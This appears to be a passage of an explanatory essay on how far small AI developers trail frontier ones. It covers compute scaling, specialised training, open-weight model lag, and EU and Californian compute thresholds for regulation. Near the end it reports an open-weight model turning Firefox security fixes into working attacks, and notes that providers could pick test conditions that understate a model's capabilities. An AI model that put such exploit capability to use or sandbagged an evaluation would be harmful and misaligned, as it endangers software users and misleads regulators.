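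The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price had narrowed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

Two models with nearly equal loss also aren't necessarily interchangeable, because a small gap in loss can be easy to detect. By their formula, the number of tokens of text an ideal observer who knows both models' predictions needs to tell with 95% confidence which is better is about 2.65 divided by the gap. A $1,000 budget starts with a removable loss of about 0.85, so after 20 years in the example above the real gap is about 0.03, and the observer needs fewer than 100 tokens. A person would need far more text.

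### Why the choice of measure matters

Gundlach returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026). The paper proves that the small developer always catches up with the large one on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, because both approach the same limit.

If a measure has no upper limit, whether the gap closes depends on how quickly the measure grows with compute, C. The gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, but never closes if the measure grows at least that fast and its growth is reasonably regular.

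The worked example shows why the boundary lies there. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are roughly t × log 3 and t × log 12. The difference between these grows every year, but their ratio stays at about 2.26. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference of about 0.82, which is the large developer's lead on this measure.

One capability can have both kinds of measure. Suppose both developers' models start with a 10% error rate on some task, and errors fall at the same rate as the removable loss did above. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% is an improvement of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

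| Years | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, growing budget | Gap in accuracy | Gap in orders of magnitude of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 1.6 points | 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 2.9 points | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.22% | 1.6 points | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.34% | 0.005% | 0.3 points | 1.85 |

After 20 years, the small developer has almost caught up in accuracy, but the gap in error rates, measured in orders of magnitude, is 20 times as large as it was after the first year. At this exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a developer with a fixed budget can't easily buy the extra reliability.

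A person who checks each answer would hardly notice the difference between error rates of 0.34% and 0.005%, but someone running a long task without supervision would. If one mistake ruins the task and every step is equally likely to go wrong, a model with the higher error rate has an even chance of completing about 200 steps, and a model with the lower rate has an even chance of completing about 14,600.

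Fogelson and colleagues find the same contrast in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The frontier's horizon has doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a small developer with a fixed budget that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and then followed the same trend at about 55% of the speed. After ten years, the frontier's horizon is about 14,000 hours and the small developer's is 67 hours. On one-hour tasks, however, the frontier model almost always succeeds and the small developer's model succeeds 97% of the time. They present these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

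Many jobs only require a system to meet a fixed standard. A chess engine on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger engine. Similarly, Airbnb's classifier only needs to apply the company's policy well enough and fast enough.

If a contract goes to whoever has the best model, the frontier developer could win it with a tiny lead, even on a measure where models' scores are converging. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover competitive rewards of this kind. Trading on forecasts probably has the same kind of reward, because a forecaster makes money only by being more accurate than the market.

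### Adding specialised training

Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Fogelson and colleagues include specialised training in their calculations. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their results apply to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change both what a model learns and how well it learns it.

As a simplification, specialisation can be treated as a one-off jump in effective compute on a single task. In the persuasion experiments, for example, the reward model helped the small open-weight models as much as multiplying their pretraining compute by about 19. The effect on the gap depends on who specialises.

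If only the small developer does, it takes the lead on that task and keeps it until the large developer's extra compute outweighs the jump. In the worked example the large developer gains a factor of four every year, so the lead lasts

years of lead = log(jump) ÷ log(4)

A 19-fold jump in effective compute keeps a developer ahead of a large one for about two years, and a 100-fold jump for about three, if the two start level. If the large developer already has 100 times as much effective compute, a 100-fold jump only produces a tie, which ends as soon as the large developer's budget grows again.

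Large developers can use specialised training too. If a small and a large developer both get a 100-fold jump from it, the removable loss of each falls by about half, and so does the gap between them. Their error rates also fall by the same factor, so the ratio between those rates doesn't change. Specialising therefore brings the small developer closer in accuracy but doesn't make it more competitive on reliability.

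Specialised training may not help small and large developers equally. According to the scaling laws for specialisation, larger models often gain more from the same extra data or training. When they do, specialised training can widen the gap between large and small developers.

Specialised training most clearly affects how soon a small developer reaches a fixed standard. With effective compute growing 3-fold a year, making up a thousandfold shortfall takes 6.3 years. A 100-fold jump from specialised training leaves a tenfold shortfall, which takes 2.1 years. On a measure with an upper limit, the small developer would eventually have reached the standard anyway, but specialised training gets it there about four years sooner.

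Spreading capabilities to small developers can be dangerous as well as useful. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms depend mostly on whether a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability. For those harms, it matters little that the largest developers have more capable models by the time small developers reach the threshold.

### What a specialist still needs from others

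A developer that specialises an existing model avoids the cost of pretraining. Qwen3-8B, the base of the 8B prover, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. On GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour, that would take 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost $2.4 million, not counting failed experiments. By contrast, TTT-Discover's training runs cost about $500 each.

Small developers therefore depend on the companies that release open-weight models, and on how far those models trail the frontier. The research group Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

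Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and the lag in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly at about seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on those with private data. The difference may mean that developers of open-weight models, deliberately or not, train more on material that resembles the public tests.

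A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

These figures measure how soon outsiders can download a capable model, not whether a developer with a small budget could have trained it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than three times as much as Qwen3-8B. If Moonshot, Alibaba and a few other companies stopped publishing models, small developers could keep using the existing ones, but those would fall further behind every month.

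Running the models is less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less.

A specialist may also need a teacher, data and a way to score attempts, and some of these are much easier to get than others. Anyone can check proofs with Lean, which is free, and the 671B prover that helped to train the 8B one is open-weight. But Airbnb owns its labels, and the reward model for persuasion needed a large proprietary model and thousands of conversations with people. Specialised training therefore spreads capabilities most easily in fields like mathematics and programming, where a program can score the attempts.

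Frontier companies can also keep their data and training methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow small developers considerably, since their argument relies on progress that everyone shares. Performance on measures with an upper limit would still converge eventually as long as some progress was shared.

### Rules that count training compute

Some regulators use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026, sets the main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", and classify it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended other parts of the Act in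 2026 but did not change this threshold.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

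A typical small model is nowhere near either threshold. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would have to train the same model on about 208 trillion tokens. A specialised training run adds almost nothing to the total. One run by Luo and colleagues took 118 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the GPU speed assumed above.

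The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen3-8B, a third is about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,400 times the compute used in the run by Luo and colleagues. Even the 100,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues spent on one 8B model would be only about a quarter of that threshold.

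A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. According to Freshfields, a law firm, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A reinforcement learning run as long as Khatri and colleagues' would exceed the second threshold, but most specialised training would not. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

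Legal duties also depend on who does the training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. If the original provider specialises the model, this counts as further development of the same model, and its existing duties continue. Another company that modifies the model enough to become a provider has to document only its own changes.

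### Compute as a first filter

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before anyone can test the finished model. Compute also tends to rise with general capability, and a high threshold spares most small developers the cost of compliance.

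A provider can contest the EU's presumption by arguing that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the period when a few companies have a large lead as a "governance window". While it lasts, a rule aimed at those companies covers most of the models with dangerous capabilities, and the companies have time to learn how to handle such models safely before everyone has them. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that restricting a rival's access to compute delays its progress on measures with an upper limit but doesn't stop it permanently.

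### Where the filter fails

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Epoch AI's estimates include models on both sides of the EU's threshold:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146 |
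| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, with little more than a quarter of the training compute. Its score is also close to that of GPT-5, which probably took over ten times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The presumption of high impact capabilities applies to GPT-4 but not to Kimi K2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less compute than the 8B model took in the calculation above. This is a rough extrapolation, and the gains may be smaller for small models.

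Governments, however, have mostly complained that the threshold covers too many models. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the current threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. Raising it would leave fewer models to supervise, but would also exempt more models as capable as Kimi K2.5.

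Training compute also doesn't measure improvements made after training. A harness like LEAP can greatly improve a model's results without any further training, and that improvement would not count toward either threshold.

Narrow specialist models, such as the lyrics-to-song model in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute is used to train them. The Act's separate rules on how AI systems are used can still apply to a specialist model of any size. But the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

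### Testing capabilities directly

The alternative is to classify models by what they can do, which the AI Act already allows. Under Article 51, a model can qualify as posing systemic risk because of its results on benchmarks and other technical evaluations, whatever its training compute.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute (Springlex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, and its ability to learn new ones (DATUREX, 2024).

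The ability to learn new tasks matters most for specialised models. An open-weight model may fail a test of a dangerous skill, then pass it after a few hundred GPU-hours of training. To detect this, evaluators would have to train the model on that skill, or on a safer one that resembles it, and then test it again. They would also have to allow for harnesses and repeated attempts, since a determined user could use both.

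In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a capability that a test of this kind should detect. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The finding is useful to a regulator whether or not the model crossed a compute threshold.

Capability tests have their own weaknesses. Evaluators can run them only on a finished model, and developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The results also vary with the prompt, the harness and the number of attempts, so a provider could choose conditions that make its model look less capable. To prevent this, regulators would have to set the conditions or run the tests themselves.

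A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must test their models before release, and the test results to decide which duties apply. Below the compute threshold, it could test the most capable open-weight models first, since many specialised models are built from these. The European Commission has the legal powers for much of this, but an internal note from early 2026 put a review of the compute threshold on the year's agenda and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

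Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may also have to control data, algorithms or new research findings. For specialised models, data may be the most practical of these to control. A developer can download a base model and rent GPUs almost anywhere, but some dangerous skills require examples or test results that few laboratories have. Restricting data wouldn't help in fields such as software security, where a developer can generate new problems and check the answers with a program.
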